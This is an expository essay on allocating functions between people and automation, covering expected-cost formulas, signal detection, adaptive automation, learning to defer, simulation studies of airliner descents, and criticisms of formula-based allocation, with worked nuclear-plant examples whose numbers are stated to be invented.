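When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI tended to improve accuracy, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to reduce it. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they were right 90 per cent of the time. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they were right 69 per cent of the time. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore bad advice.

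The type of task mattered too. Combinations tended to lose on tasks that involved making a decision and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, although far fewer experiments tested creation tasks.

This comes closer to a usable rule than anything in the research on degrees of automation. A designer who has measured how well the people and the system each perform the real task can predict whether combining them is likely to help. However, the measurements have to be current. A better AI model could overtake people at the task, and an allocation that was sensible with the old model might then be harmful. Averages over many ordinary cases are also a poor guide to rare and serious mistakes. A hospital might accept slightly lower average accuracy from a doctor and an AI together if the doctor caught the few errors that would kill a patient,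 but it would need separate evidence that the doctor did catch them.

### What a design team could predict

Suppose the team designing the response to a tube rupture must choose between software that isolates the generator only after the operator approves and software that isolates it unless the operator objects. The team can be fairly confident that the second, more automated version will isolate the generator faster when the software is right. This follows partly from how the software works, and the experiments also support it, mostly for students and less consistently for professionals.

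The team has some reason to expect operators to recover more slowly with the more automated version if the software is wrong. Bainbridge's argument explains why this might happen, and the 2014 meta-analysis found it in about half of the experiments that looked for it. Slower recovery is still only a reasonable worry for licensed crews in a complex plant. Situation awareness is harder to predict, because researchers disagree even about whether automation improves or worsens it. Workload during the emergency will probably fall, but the crew could find the automated version more hurried.

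None of this research would let the team estimate, for example, that the automatic version saves four minutes but doubles the chance of isolating the wrong generator. The team needs figures roughly like these to decide whether the time saved is worth the risk. Figures from other plants might not help much, because the effects depend on how often this software is wrong, what the display shows when it is, and how recently the crew has practised disagreeing with it.

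## Can the best allocation be calculated?

If the design team had figures for how often operators and software would each make errors when isolating a ruptured steam generator, it could use them in a formula to find which option has the lower expected cost. The arithmetic is easy, but some of the inputs are hard to measure, and others are value judgements that can't be measured.

### Comparing expected costs

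Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion for deciding whether a person or automation should detect a failure. It compares expected values, meaning the average result over many occasions. The designer needs to know how likely a failure is, how often the person and the automation each miss one or raise a false alarm, and what correct and incorrect decisions are worth. If correct decisions count as zero, a simplified version is:

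expected cost = p(1 − H)M + (1 − p)FA

Here p is the probability of a failure, H is the proportion of failures detected, and M is the cost of missing one. F is the proportion of harmless occasions that produce a false alarm, and A is the cost of each false alarm. The first term is the average cost of misses and the second is the average cost of false alarms.

The numbers in this example are invented. An occasion is a set of abnormal readings that might mean a tube has ruptured, and a tube has in fact ruptured on one occasion in a thousand. The automation detects 99 per cent of ruptures, but also isolates a generator needlessly on 1 per cent of the other occasions. Operators detect 95 per cent of ruptures and isolate a generator needlessly on 0.1 per cent of the other occasions. A needless isolation counts as one unit of harm, and a missed rupture as M units.

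| | Average cost of misses | Average cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.001 × 0.01 × M = 0.00001M | 0.999 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.00999 |
| Operators | 0.001 × 0.05 × M = 0.00005M | 0.999 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.000999 |

Automation reduces the cost of misses by 0.00004M and increases the cost of false alarms by 0.008991, so it has the lower total cost only if M is more than 0.008991 ÷ 0.00004, or about 225. If one abnormal set of readings in a hundred meant a rupture, the threshold would fall to about 22, because there would be fewer harmless sets of readings for each rupture. In general, when automation detects more failures but also raises more false alarms, the threshold for M/A is (1 − p)/p multiplied by the difference in false-alarm rates and divided by the difference in detection rates.

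This formal method doesn't require an exact value for M. If everyone agrees that a missed rupture is at least a thousand times as bad as a needless isolation, they can choose automation. But if their estimates range from 50 to 500, they can't use the formula to decide. Choosing M is a value judgement, because a missed rupture might release radioactive steam, while a needless isolation might lose a day's electricity and temporarily remove one way of cooling the reactor.

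The probability of a failure, p, also depends on what the team counts as an occasion. If the team counts every small fluctuation, p will be much lower than if it counts only strongly abnormal readings. The false-alarm rates will change too, so the team has to use the same definition throughout.

Small errors in detection rates can change the threshold a lot, even though these rates look like the most objective inputs. Suppose crews isolate the right generator in 95 of 100 simulated ruptures. Their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 per cent, so the threshold could be anywhere from about 90 to about 900. The team could narrow the range by running many more simulations, if it could spare the crews and believed that they would behave the same way in a real emergency.

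The formula also has no term for isolating the wrong generator, which is neither a miss nor a false alarm in the usual sense. The team could add one, with its own probability and cost, but someone would first have to notice the omission without help from the formula.

Expected cost isn't the only criterion, as Sheridan and Parasuraman acknowledge. A regulator might insist that no more than 2 per cent of ruptures go undetected, whatever the number of false alarms. The automation in the example would meet this limit and the operators wouldn't, even if M were only 50.

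The calculation is most convincing when the monetary cost of each error is known. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) works through a case in which an alert indicates that a milk container is empty and the operator must decide whether to start cleaning it. Inspecting a container that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels, while cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. When the alert sounds and the operator agrees with it, the probability that the container is empty is 0.99997. Inspecting would therefore waste almost 750 shekels on average, and cleaning would waste less than one. The operator should start cleaning even when he suspects that the alert is false, because the alert is much more reliable than he is. The operator's share of responsibility is zero by the paper's measure.

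### Is the person worse, or just more cautious?

In the tube rupture example, automation catches more ruptures, but that doesn't necessarily mean it recognises them better, because a person or a machine can catch more ruptures by reacting to weaker evidence. Without a limit or penalty on false alarms, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which models how people and automated checkers find errors, therefore holds the false-alarm rate fixed.

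Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell two situations apart, from the willingness to raise an alarm. In the simplest version of the theory, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The automation has a d′ of 4.65 and the operators 4.74, so the operators are slightly better at recognising a rupture.

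If engineers reset the software to raise needless alarms only 0.1 per cent of the time, the same rate as the operators, it would detect about 94 per cent of ruptures. The operators detect slightly more, so they would be the better choice at any value of M. A team that compared the two at their original settings might conclude that machines should detect ruptures, only because the software was set to react more readily. The team should therefore choose the best setting for each before comparing them.

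### Using both

A person and a machine can also be used together. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), their highest possible combined sensitivity is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. In the example, that is about 6.6. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the combination would miss about one rupture in 5,000, compared with one in 20 for the operators alone.

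That figure is too optimistic to rely on. The formula assumes that the person and the software combine their degrees of confidence in the best possible way, and that their errors are unrelated. But a faulty level gauge could mislead both. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best possible combination would miss about one rupture in 100. Combining the two would still be worthwhile, but they would miss fifty times as many ruptures as the first calculation gave.

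Engineers usually choose the alarm setting that gives the automatic monitor the best results on its own. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, found that this setting isn't the best one when a person is also monitoring. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, their work showed that adding automation may improve on the person alone only if the automation's false-alarm rate is fairly low. People who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones, and the problem is worse when failures are rare. With the invented figures and a failure probability of 0.001, about ten of every eleven alarms from the automation would be false.

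Another calculation compares a warning with automatic action. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) consider a car whose computer detects that the vehicle ahead is braking hard and the driver isn't responding. The computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes. To prevent an accident either way, it must detect both the danger and the driver's failure to brake, but a warning must also get the driver to respond.

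With invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.8, automatic braking prevents the accident 94 per cent of the time and a warning 75 per cent. Automatic braking will never do worse on this measure, because it leaves out a step that can fail. But if the computer wrongly detects danger, a warning only annoys the driver, while sudden braking may cause a rear-end collision. The team must again weigh the two errors. It could reduce false detections by letting the computer gather evidence for longer, but a later warning would leave the driver less time to respond.

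Inagaki and Sheridan multiply the probabilities because they assume the computer's two judgements fail independently. If both depend on the same faulty electronics, the product will be wrong.

Calculations based on normal operation can also undervalue the person as a backup. In the model from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, baseline evidence, human checking and automated checking each add to the precision with which the team can detect an error. Suppose they contribute 1, 4 and 20 in invented units, the error has size 1, and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. While the automated checker works, removing the human raises the chance of missing an error from 0.04 to 0.17 per cent, which might seem acceptable to save money. If the automated checker fails completely, the chance of a miss is 28 per cent with the human and 74 per cent without. A team that calculates only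 the first pair of figures could let the human skill disappear because it doesn't see how much the skill would matter in an outage.

### When the best allocation changes

Comparing expected costs can also show that no fixed allocation is best. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes his analysis of an engine failure during take-off. Pilots are supposed to stop if the aircraft is below a speed known as V1, and continue if it has reached that speed. They have only a second or two to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and start to act. The sensor may be wrong, and another event, such as a burst tyre, may produce similar symptoms.

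Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert and found that the pilot should make the decision when the aircraft is far below V1, but the computer should make it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. A second's hesitation matters little at low speed but could use up the remaining runway at high speed. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation.

He also showed that pilots could keep authority over the decision at all times only if designers changed the display. Instead of "Engine failure", which means the pilot should stop before V1 but continue after it, the display would show "Go" or "Abort". In later experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

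### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation is dynamic allocation with stated criteria for when to reassign functions. Inagaki traces the idea to a project that began in 1974 at the University of Illinois, where researchers funded by the US Air Force were working on artificial intelligence for cockpits. They found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable actions that conflicted with each other. The Fitts list didn't help, because it assigned every function to either the person or the machine. William Rouse, one of the researchers, asked why a function that either could perform acceptably should always be assigned to the same one.

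Walden and Rouse used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to model how a pilot divides attention. In their model, events that need attention are the customers and the pilot is the only server. A large flying error goes to the front of the queue, so the pilot interrupts other work to correct it.

A simple queue shows why this might justify a change of allocation. Suppose an operator takes a minute on average to handle an event, and both the arrivals and the handling times vary randomly. At 30 events an hour, each takes an average of two minutes from arrival to completion. At 54 an hour, the average is ten minutes, because a queue builds up whenever several arrive close together. If software took over 18 of the 54, the average for the remaining 36 would fall to two and a half minutes. At quiet times the same help would save much less than a minute per event, and the operator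 might be better off doing the work and staying familiar with the plant.

In 1977, Rouse proposed reallocating functions to keep an operator's workload near an optimal level. This requires a trigger. Inagaki groups triggers into three kinds:

| Trigger | Example in a control room | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A critical event | Software takes over routine monitoring when the reactor trips | The same event may overload one operator and hardly trouble another |
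| A measurement of the operator | Software takes over when heart rate or response times pass a limit | Sensors can be intrusive or oversensitive, and poor performance shows up only after the operator needed help |
| A model of the operator | Software takes over when the model predicts an overload | The model must represent the operator accurately |

Engineers can write each trigger as a rule. For example, if the operator's estimated workload rises above 80 on some scale, software takes over a particular function. This makes the method formal, but engineers still have to choose the scale, the limit and the function.

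With a single limit, control may pass back and forth repeatedly when the workload stays close to it. In one experiment, Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. Engineers could use two limits, so that software takes over above 80 but returns the work only below 60. The operator would still have to notice each change. Abbass (2019) warns in *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence* that reallocating functions can distract people and disturb their situation awareness, which could make a busy operator's job harder.

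Engineers also have to decide whether the operator or the computer should change the allocation. Rouse argued that the people who most need help are too busy to ask for it. In experiments by Harris and colleagues, letting people start the automation themselves seemed less helpful when workload could change suddenly, and tired people were less likely to switch it on. But Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to use automation. Some combat aircraft use a compromise to avoid hitting the ground. The computer first warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond.

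Some evidence suggests that adaptive automation helps overall. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies and found that it improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.5. The benefits were largest when changes in automation were triggered by the operator's state, such as workload, and smallest when they were triggered by performance. This evidence is fairly weak, because the paper gives approximate averages without the results of each study. It also compares adaptive automation with a mixture of manual control and fixed automation, so some of the benefit may come from having any automation at all.

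### Learning to defer

Adaptive automation usually transfers a function for a period of time. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, instead allocates each case separately. Developers train a machine-learning model to answer some cases and pass the others to a person. The aim is to minimise the average over all the training cases of:

(1 − r) × cost of the model's answer + r × (cost of the person's answer + k)

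For each case, the model either answers or passes the case to a person. The best rule is to pass on a case when the expected cost of the person's mistakes, plus the cost of their time, is lower than the expected cost of the model's mistakes. If every mistake costs the same and the person's time is free, the person should get the cases that they are more likely to get right than the model is. Developers can train the model and the passing rule together, so the model doesn't have to do well on cases that it will pass on.

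Learning to defer requires examples with correct answers, as ordinary training does, but it also requires data on how a person answered, or would have answered, each example. Those answers should come from people like those who will do the job, and there must be enough of them to show which kinds of case people find difficult. For tube ruptures, nearly all of these answers would have to come from simulator sessions.

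Suppose a team has 1,000 simulated ruptures, again with invented results. The readings are consistent in 900 and conflict in the other 100. Software identifies the right generator in 99 per cent of the consistent cases and 70 per cent of the conflicting ones. Operators do so in 96 per cent and 85 per cent respectively.

| Who identifies the generator | Consistent readings | Conflicting readings | Total correct |
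|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 891 | 70 | 961 |
| Operators | 864 | 85 | 949 |
| Software, but operators when readings conflict | 891 | 85 | 976 |

Allocating the job by overall accuracy would give all of it to software and lead to 15 more errors than dividing the cases between people and software. The discouraging average in the 2024 meta-analysis of people working with AI therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from dividing cases this way.

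The software can pass on only the cases it can identify as difficult. If a rupture produces an unfamiliar pattern of readings, the software might give a wrong answer with high confidence and never pass the case to the operator. The training data are also least likely to include such cases. Good results on past examples would therefore be weak evidence of how the system handles them, and the team would need to test it on new kinds of emergency, with the operators who will receive the difficult cases.

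### What the two rules assume

Both rules are easiest to calculate when tasks are independent. The simple queue assumes that events arrive independently, but a single broken tube can set off many alarms within a few minutes. A trigger based on average workload over the past half hour would respond too late. Learning to defer also treats each case separately. An operator who gets 85 per cent of conflicting cases right one at a time may do much worse when several arrive together, and the training data won't show this if each simulation presented only one.

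Errors can also carry over from one task to the next. *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* describes a trial in which people and automation divided the work of controlling a robot. Operators who controlled it directly had no failures in 80 opportunities. In two arrangements with automated sections, 15 per cent and almost 19 per cent of opportunities ended in failure. Many of these failures happened because small errors in the robot's map accumulated until the robot got lost. A team that tested each movement separately, starting with an accurate map, could have missed the problem.

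The second assumption is that human performance is stable. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied how drivers responded when automated steering failed without warning. Response times depended on how severe the failure was and how much mental work the driver was already doing, and varied both between drivers and for the same driver. The paper's model includes these differences and predicts a range of response times. A range is more useful for allocation than a single average because the slowest responses are the most likely to end in a crash.

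Adaptive automation is meant to handle changes in the operator, but it assumes that a given trigger level always indicates the same need for help. A limit that suits an average operator may trigger help too late for someone who is already struggling and too early for someone with attention to spare. Learning to defer is more vulnerable to such changes because it relies on records of people's past performance. Once operators see only the conflicting cases, they lose practice at the ordinary ones and may gradually become worse at both. If their accuracy on conflicting cases fell from 85 to 65 per cent, the divided arrangement would get 956 of the 1,000 cases right, fewer than the software alone. The software would keep passing cases to them until someone measured their performance again.

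People using either rule must also agree on what they are trying to achieve. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of the emergency procedure for a tube rupture at three levels of automation. Level 6, where the computer acts unless the operator objects, had the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, where it acts and then informs the operator, was best for mental workload. An adaptive system could switch to either level, but only after someone had decided whether time or workload mattered more.

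*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) proposes reallocating work within a team of people and autonomous agents according to how much its members trust one another. It illustrates this with four simulated agents in a maze. The researchers gave each agent a capability score from 0 to 3 on four functions, based on their own assumptions about the agents. Two agents have the same total score of 9, but one is much better at collecting tokens and the other at helping teammates. The total hides this difference because it treats the abilities as equally valuable, which may not suit a particular mission.

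In learning to defer, much of the disagreement is likely to be about k, the penalty for interrupting a person. In the tube rupture example, passing on 100 conflicting cases produces 15 more correct answers, which is worthwhile only if each extra correct answer outweighs about seven interruptions. Almost everyone would agree that it does for a ruptured steam generator. If an office used the same method to check invoices, the manager who pays for mistakes and the clerk who gets interrupted could reasonably choose different values of k, and the trained model would then pass on different cases.

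## Can an allocation be measured in simulation before the system is built?

Expected-cost formulas and deferral rules leave out most of the timing of the work. A pilot may have enough total time for all the tasks and still get into trouble because several come up in the same minute, or because an alert sounds halfway through a checklist. Amy Pritchett, So-Young Kim and Karen Feigh looked for such problems by simulating the work. They developed their approach at Georgia Tech, in the project behind Johnson's NASA report, and tried it on an airliner descending to land.

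### What an effective allocation requires

In *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014), Feigh and Pritchett argue that designers should allocate functions deliberately and early, while they can still consider the main trade-offs. At that stage there is no technology or interface to test with real operators, so designers need another way to find out whether an allocation will work.

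Feigh and Pritchett require each person or machine to be capable of performing its assigned functions, both individually and all together. These functions include teamwork, the extra work of coordinating when people and machines divide a job. They call the job itself taskwork.

A pilot who controls an aircraft's speed by hand, for example, has one continuous task. If the autopilot controls it, the pilot has to enter a target speed, and enter a new one whenever air traffic control asks for a change. A pilot who is still accountable for the speed also has to check that the autopilot is following the target. The substitution assumption that Dekker and Woods criticised leaves out this extra work, but a simulation can estimate the amount.

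### How the simulation works

The model has three parts. Resources are facts about the situation, such as the current airspeed or the target altitude. Actions read some resources and change others. Agents, here the pilot and the automation, carry out the actions. To try a different allocation, the researchers give some actions to a different agent and add any teamwork the new arrangement needs.

Each action has a duration, a priority and a time when it is next due. The program then repeats a simple cycle:

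1. It finds the action that is due soonest and passes it to the agent responsible for carrying it out.
2. If a simulated pilot already has as many tasks as they can handle, the lowest-priority task has to wait.
3. The action changes the relevant resources and sets the time when it will next be due. For example, the pilot checks progress towards the next point on the route more often as the aircraft gets closer to it.

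From the record of each run, the researchers calculate measures of eight possible problems with an allocation. Johnson defines them for the descent roughly as follows:

| Possible problem | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Workload | Count the pilot's actions, add up their durations, and record when demand exceeds the pilot's limit |
| Incoherence | Find the percentage of functions in the model that one agent handles alone (higher is better) |
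| Mismatch between responsibility and authority | Count the functions that the automation performs but the pilot is accountable for, and the monitoring this creates |
| Interruptions by automation | Count the alerts that interrupt the pilot during a checklist or briefing |
| Automation outside its boundary conditions | Add up the time when the aircraft is too far from its planned height or speed, or needs to descend faster than a set limit allows |
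| Poor fit with how people adapt | Judge whether the allocation suits a pilot who is planning ahead, following a routine or just reacting |
| Unstable work | Find the percentage of the pilot's actions that the pilot didn't expect at all, or couldn't time in advance |
| Poor mission performance | Record engine thrust, time to land, and violations of height or speed restrictions |

The sixth metric is a judgement by the modeller, so even this set isn't entirely numerical. The incoherence score also depends on how the modeller divides the work into functions. Johnson advises using it to compare allocations within one model, not as an absolute score.

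### A descent into Los Angeles

The simulated aircraft, a Boeing 747-400, starts at about 31,000 feet and descends towards a runway at Los Angeles. The researchers compared four allocations:

- **Highly automated.** Air traffic control sends instructions directly to the flight computer, which plans and flies the route. The pilot monitors it, runs the checklists, and operates the flaps and landing gear. No airline used this arrangement at the time.
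- **Mostly automated.** The flight computer still plans and flies the route, but the pilot receives the instructions and enters them.
- **Mixed.** The computer follows the route across the ground, while the pilot sets targets for height and speed.
- **Mostly manual.** The pilot sets all the targets, including heading, and the autopilot holds them.

The study simulated each allocation in a normal descent and in three kinds of abnormal descent. In the first, the controller is too late in giving permission to descend. In the second, the controller unexpectedly changes the route. In the third, the aircraft meets an unexpected tailwind of 30, 50 or 80 knots. Each abnormal kind had three versions, so there were ten scenarios including the normal descent.

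The researchers also varied how the simulated pilot worked. A strategic pilot plans ahead and checks often, a tactical pilot checks at regular intervals, and an opportunistic pilot does only what is immediately necessary. The pilot could handle up to three, seven or fifty tasks at once, and fifty was effectively no limit. All the combinations came to 360 simulated descents.

These are some of the averages. The rows cover somewhat different sets of runs, so the averages can be used to compare the four allocations within a row, but not to compare different rows.

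| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's actions per flight, with no task limit | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions that one agent handles alone | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Functions with a mismatch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interruptions per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Seconds too far from the commanded speed | 146 | 147 | 161 | 157 |
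| Seconds needing a faster descent than the limit allowed | 172 | 177 | 109 | 74 |
| Seconds over 400 feet from the planned height, after a late clearance | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 |

Automation changed the pilot's work more clearly than it reduced it. In the two more automated arrangements, most of the pilot's actions were monitoring. The highly automated arrangement needed 30 per cent fewer actions than the mostly manual one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Sending instructions directly to the computer saved the pilot almost no work compared with entering them by hand, partly because the pilot still had to confirm the messages.

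The mixed arrangement was the busiest because the pilot had to monitor the computer's part of the job and set targets for the rest. The actions added up to about 40 minutes of work in a descent that normally takes about 28, so the simulated pilot often had to do more than one thing at a time.

When the researchers limited the pilot to three tasks at once, the pilot usually dropped monitoring first. This is a particular concern for the more automated arrangements, which rely on the pilot to notice when the computer is doing the wrong thing.

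### Where the metrics disagreed

The highly automated allocation had the fewest interruptions, and the mostly manual one had the clearest division of work and no mismatches. The pilot's work was also more predictable in the two more manual allocations. Thrust and time to land didn't differ noticeably, so fuel and time didn't help to choose between the allocations.

Which arrangements violated fewer restrictions depended on the scenario. After a late clearance, the aircraft had to descend steeply. The more manual arrangements did better because a pilot could command a steeper descent than the flight computer's preset limit allowed. In the tailwind, the more automated arrangements did better because the computer corrected the flight path continuously, while a strategic pilot normally checked it every 15 seconds and a tactical pilot once a minute.

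*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) advises designers to examine the metrics together because they may conflict, but someone still has to decide how to handle any conflict.

The conflict between scenarios is the easier one to resolve. An airline could find out how often its aircraft receive late clearances and how often they meet strong tailwinds, estimate how serious the violations are in each case, and weight the results accordingly. Such data would not show how many interrupted checklists are as bad as one extra function for the pilot to supervise. A person would have to choose that number, just as a person chooses the cost of a missed failure in an expected-cost calculation.

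The simulation can still help a team reject options without choosing any weights. In the table, the mixed arrangement is better than the mostly manual one only on interruptions, and by just 0.04 per flight. Unless the other measures gave a reason to keep it, a team could reasonably drop it and concentrate on the difficult choice among the remaining arrangements.

Some of the numbers also depend on judgements the researchers made when defining the metrics. The mostly manual arrangement has no mismatches because they assumed that a certified autopilot could be responsible for holding heading, airspeed and vertical speed. If the pilot is responsible for those too, every arrangement has three more mismatches. The ranking stays the same, but a rule that rejected any allocation with a mismatch would then reject all four. The limit on the rate of descent is the computer's preset value in the two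 more automated arrangements and the aircraft's physical maximum in the other two, which means that row partly compares different limits.

### Automation levels as sets of actions

Besides counting problems, one can test an allocation in advance by asking whether the automation can guarantee safety with the actions available to it. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) take this approach in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers jointly control physical equipment). They define a level of automation as the set of actions that a design lets the machine take. For example, one design might let a car warn the driver, and another might let it brake as well.

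They begin with a simulated driver following another car on a single-lane road. The driver is a program written in ACT-R, a psychological model of how people perceive, decide and act. It adjusts the car's acceleration according to the time headway, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed:

change in acceleration = k₁ × change in headway + k₂ × (headway − preferred headway) × elapsed time

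The first term is the driver's response to a change in the gap, and the second moves the driver back towards the preferred gap. The constants k₁ and k₂ set the strength of each response.

This driver is too complicated to analyse directly, so a learning program builds a simpler version. The program gives the driver many sequences of headways, records the responses, and treats two sequences as leading to the same state if the driver responds in the same way to whatever comes next. It then tests the simpler version on random sequences and corrects any mistakes. With four possible headways, the simpler version had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway.

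The last step treats driving as a game between the automation and everything it can't control, including the driver, the car in front and errors in the sensors. A program called UPPAAL searches for a strategy that keeps the car behind the one in front whatever the modelled opponents do. If there is no such strategy, the designers can give the automation more actions or refine the model of the driver, then search again.

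This test could give designers a formal reason to choose a level. If no strategy works when the car can only warn, but one works when it can also brake, then warnings aren't enough for this simulated driver. But several levels might pass, and the test wouldn't show which to choose. A team might decide to always give the machine the smallest set of actions that works. That rule wouldn't settle a choice between a car that can brake but not steer and one that can steer but not brake, because neither set contains the other.

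Hajnorouzi and colleagues haven't made such a comparison yet. They tried one design, which accepts the driver's choice when there is no hazard, gives a hint when the risk is low, and forces the car to slow down when the risk is high. Using UPPAAL, they found a strategy that kept the following car behind the leader. But in a simulation excerpt they published, the car twice speeds up in the no-hazard mode when the driver has chosen to brake or keep a steady speed, although the automation should accept that choice.

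### How realistic is the simulated person?

Johnson's simulation uses a model of the autopilot's behaviour that researchers had already used and validated in earlier studies with people, but its model of the pilot had no comparable test. Johnson counts the metrics as validated if they detect problems that earlier research had described, such as automation replacing manual work with monitoring. The metrics did detect these problems, but the researchers knew about them when they wrote the model. The simulated pilot drops monitoring first when overloaded because the researchers usually gave monitoring a low priority. The simulation is useful for working out the consequences of this plausible assumption about pilots, but it can't confirm the assumption.

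The late-clearance result has the same weakness. The researchers assumed that the pilot wouldn't notice the computer's preset limit on the rate of descent, although a pilot can override it. They meant this assumption to represent how hard the automation is to understand. If most real pilots did notice the limit, the more manual arrangements might lose much of their advantage in that scenario.

The simulated pilot is also unrealistically orderly. It always returns to an interrupted task, so the simulation misses one of the main risks of interruptions, that a pilot will forget the rest of a checklist. It stays in one mode (strategic, tactical or opportunistic) for the whole flight, even when overloaded. Every action counts equally towards its task limit, from a glance at the altitude to a briefing. It also can't be surprised, because the modeller has to write its response to an event in advance.

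The simulated controller is simpler still, since it issues instructions at fixed times. In the mostly manual arrangement with a tailwind, strategic pilots unexpectedly did worse than the others. Johnson suggests that the wind brought the aircraft to the next point before the controller was due to clear it lower, so it levelled off and then had too little distance left to descend. A real controller might have seen the aircraft coming and cleared it sooner.

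Running more simulations wouldn't fix these problems. The 360 descents differ because the researchers changed the conditions, and a statistically significant difference between two allocations doesn't show whether the same difference would appear with real pilots.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues had the advantage of starting from a validated driver model, but they modified and then simplified it. The simplified driver always responds the same way to the same sequence of headways, whereas real drivers' responses vary, as Mole and colleagues found when automated steering failed. UPPAAL's guarantee covers only the simplified driver. The framework includes a step for testing the strategy against the full driver model and using any failures to improve the simplified one, but Hajnorouzi and colleagues didn't apply that refinement in the driving study. They say the method still needs tests with real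 people.

Researchers can run such tests on either method before the product is finished. According to *Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation*, they can take the same metrics from people working in a realistic simulator. A team could have airline pilots fly a few of the Los Angeles descents and compare their actions with the model's predictions, particularly which checks they dropped when busy and whether they noticed the limit on the rate of descent.

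## What are the arguments against allocating functions by formula?

Better data and more realistic simulated pilots would make a formal method more accurate, but several critics argue that this wouldn't fix the main problems with allocating functions by formula. A few would drop function allocation altogether.

### Is function allocation a fiction?

In 1993, Robert Fuld called function allocation a fiction in the magazine *Ergonomics in Design*. Many major textbooks still recommended formal allocation, but he had found it problematic and frustrating on design projects. In 2000 he accepted that it was a useful theory, but still did not consider it a practical method.

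When a team buys a proven control system for a new plant, many of the allocations come with it. If the team then fills in a form explaining why software closes the valves, it is giving reasons for a decision that nobody on the team made. Filling in the form might still be worthwhile, because someone could notice that the reasons don't fit the new plant.

Hancock and Scallen (1996), in *The Future of Function Allocation*, wrote that Fuld's criticisms hadn't surprised them, but they were worried that nobody had replied, which could mean that human factors specialists agreed with him that function allocation had failed. The silence is weak evidence of agreement, since designers who found the method useful may simply have kept using it. But Hancock and Scallen also thought that designers never know enough about a situation to describe every task in the terms of the Fitts list and divide the tasks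 accordingly. This concedes a good deal to Fuld, because designers can't apply a formula without those descriptions.

In 1997, the annual meeting of HFES debated a more extreme claim, that nobody can ever allocate functions between people and machines rationally. *Can the allocation of function between humans and machines ever be done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) lists Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew as speakers for the motion, and David Woods and Peter Hancock as speakers against it. Harold Price, who had worked on the 1983 procedure for nuclear plants, and Alphonse Chapanis, a co-author of the 1951 report, commented afterwards.

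The motion that allocation has no rational basis is much stronger than the claim that there is no algorithm for it. A doctor deciding whether to operate may have no algorithm either, but she can give reasons, a colleague can criticise them, and a new test result can change her mind. Her decision has a rational basis even though another good doctor might decide differently. To defend the motion, a critic would have to show that nobody can give good reasons for preferring one allocation to another.

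The claim that functions should never be allocated by formula seems false, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. A reactor may need to shut down faster than a person can reliably react, which is a good reason to automate the shutdown. The weaker claim, that no formula can do the whole job of allocation, is much harder to dismiss.

Thomas Sheridan, who chaired the debate, seems to have accepted only the weaker claim. In *Function allocation: algorithm, alchemy or apostasy?*, Sheridan (2000) complained that many human factors engineers had treated the Fitts list as gospel, but he did not give up on the subject. His expected-cost method with Parasuraman and his later defence of levels of automation suggest that formulas can settle narrow decisions when the error rates are known, and that lists and scales help people think about the rest.

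### Formulas describe people in machine terms

Jordan objected that the Fitts list compares people and machines in terms that suit machines, and the same objection applies to formulas. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that human engineering tried from the start to make people perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them with, and that Fitts's main remedies were training, design and automation. If that is right, a formula that scores operators on speed and consistency may become a standard that operators have to meet, and their other contributions may be neglected.

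In 1987, the psychologist James Reason restated Jordan's point as the paradox that a machine should do any task someone can describe exactly, and only a flexible person can do the rest. On this view, a formula is useless for any task that needs a person, because nobody can write down what the person does.

The expected-cost formula for detecting a tube rupture represents the operators only by their detection and false-alarm rates, so it omits how they achieve those rates. For example, an operator who telephones a colleague to check a radiation reading will detect more ruptures, but the phone call doesn't appear in the formula. If the plant later cuts the staff who take those readings, the detection rate will fall, and engineers who looked only at the formula will have had no warning.

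However, a formula needs only a measurement of what a person achieves, not the exact description of their method on which Reason's paradox depends. Engineers can count how often crews isolate the right generator in a simulator, and the result will include the effect of the telephone calls whether or not anyone understands them. The objection is therefore stronger against a sheet that rates people on separate abilities than against a test of the whole job.

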